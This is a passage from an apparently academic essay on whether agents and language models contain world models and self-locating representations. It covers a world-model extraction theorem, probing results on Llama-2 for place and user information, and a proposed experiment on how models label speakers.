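In the proof, we extract the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. We could ask the robot to make the door open either at most k times in ten pushes or more than k times, and require it to commit to one alternative with its first action. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the second alternative is more likely when k is 6, and the first is more likely when k is 7. A perfect agent will therefore switch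 from the second to the first as k goes from 6 to 7, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

An agent that cares only about the next state needn't contain a world model. A robot that wants to be through the door after one action will push if pushing is the action most likely to work, whether it works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the policy of a perfect agent of this kind.

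They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumptions, but the extracted models still had a low average error if the agents did well on most long goals.

The recovered model is centred in one way. It gives the probability of each next state after each of this agent's actions, so it has a slot for those actions, as AIXI's hypotheses do. But the theorem doesn't restrict how we describe the states. On the ring with doors at cells 1 and 2, "cell 1" could be "a door here and another one ahead", and "cell 4" could be "no door here but one ahead". Each cell gets a different description, so replacing the numbers with these egocentric descriptions wouldn't change the probabilities. The theorem therefore neither supports nor undermines the format claim.

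The theorem also doesn't test the position claim, because an agent that observes the complete state already has whatever information the state contains about its own place. A robot that sees only the doors doesn't observe the complete state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the doors are at cells 1 and 3, "a door here and none ahead" fits both cells, and the robot has to work out which one it is in. Richens and colleagues leave open what agents must learn when they can observe only part of their environment. They also note that they recover how the environment works, which may differ from the model an agent uses to choose its actions.

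### Whose "here" is it in a language model?

Language models learn from text by many writers, who use "I", "here" and "now" for different people, places and times. Unlike input from one camera or pair of eyes, this text has no single point of view. Some of it, such as an atlas, is equally useful to a reader anywhere.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama-2, a family of language models, represents the locations of named places. Their probes predicted latitude and longitude from the models' activity. Garg checked this result too, because the spelling of a place's name can indicate where it is. Short sequences of letters alone predicted 61% of the variation in location for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between these baselines and perfect prediction, so the models seem to contain geographical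 information beyond spelling.

The evidence is much weaker for New York City. There the letters alone predicted 33% of the variation, while the probes predicted 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. The names often contain boroughs and numbers, so these scores don't show that the models have a map of the city.

Latitude and longitude don't depend on who is speaking, so the worldwide result is evidence of allocentric information. A linear probe could also give degrees east and north of Paris, because moving the origin only adds a constant, as it does in the maps that robots make. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama-2 measures locations from Greenwich. It also doesn't show that the model represents any place as its own location.

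If a language model has a centre, it could be at least three things: the running copy of the program (the *instance*), the conversation, or the character who is speaking. Suppose an operator moves a conversation to another computer halfway through. The instance changes, but the conversation and the character continue, and the most likely next word stays the same. Learning to predict text therefore does little to make a model represent the instance.

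Which instance of the model is running matters more if it can run programs or delete files, because the results then depend on which computer receives its commands. Even so, the model may not need to represent which computer that is. The connection can ensure that commands for "this machine" reach the right one, just as the address 127.0.0.1 always refers to the machine using it. It is harder for connections to replace a representation of the present time. A model can't learn today's date from old text, so it has to get the date from the conversation or another current source.

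Predicting the next word in a conversation requires information about who is speaking and what they know. Yida Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2's activity with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played, and their writers had deliberately revealed these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't settle whether the model represents its user.

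Othello-GPT suggests that a model writing both sides of a dialogue could label earlier remarks as the current speaker's or the other person's, and swap the labels at each turn. "I" would then refer to the current speaker in the dialogue, not to the model. But users and assistants have different roles, unlike black and white in Othello, so a model might do better with the fixed labels "user" and "assistant". If the model only ever spoke as the assistant, the label "assistant" could work like the private name "JP" in the argument from Millikan.

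To help determine whether a model labels remarks relative to the current speaker or by fixed character, researchers could have it write both parts of a conversation. They could then train a probe on one character's turns to identify which earlier remarks were the current speaker's. The probe should still work on the other character's turns if the labels are relative, but should swap the two speakers if the labels are fixed.
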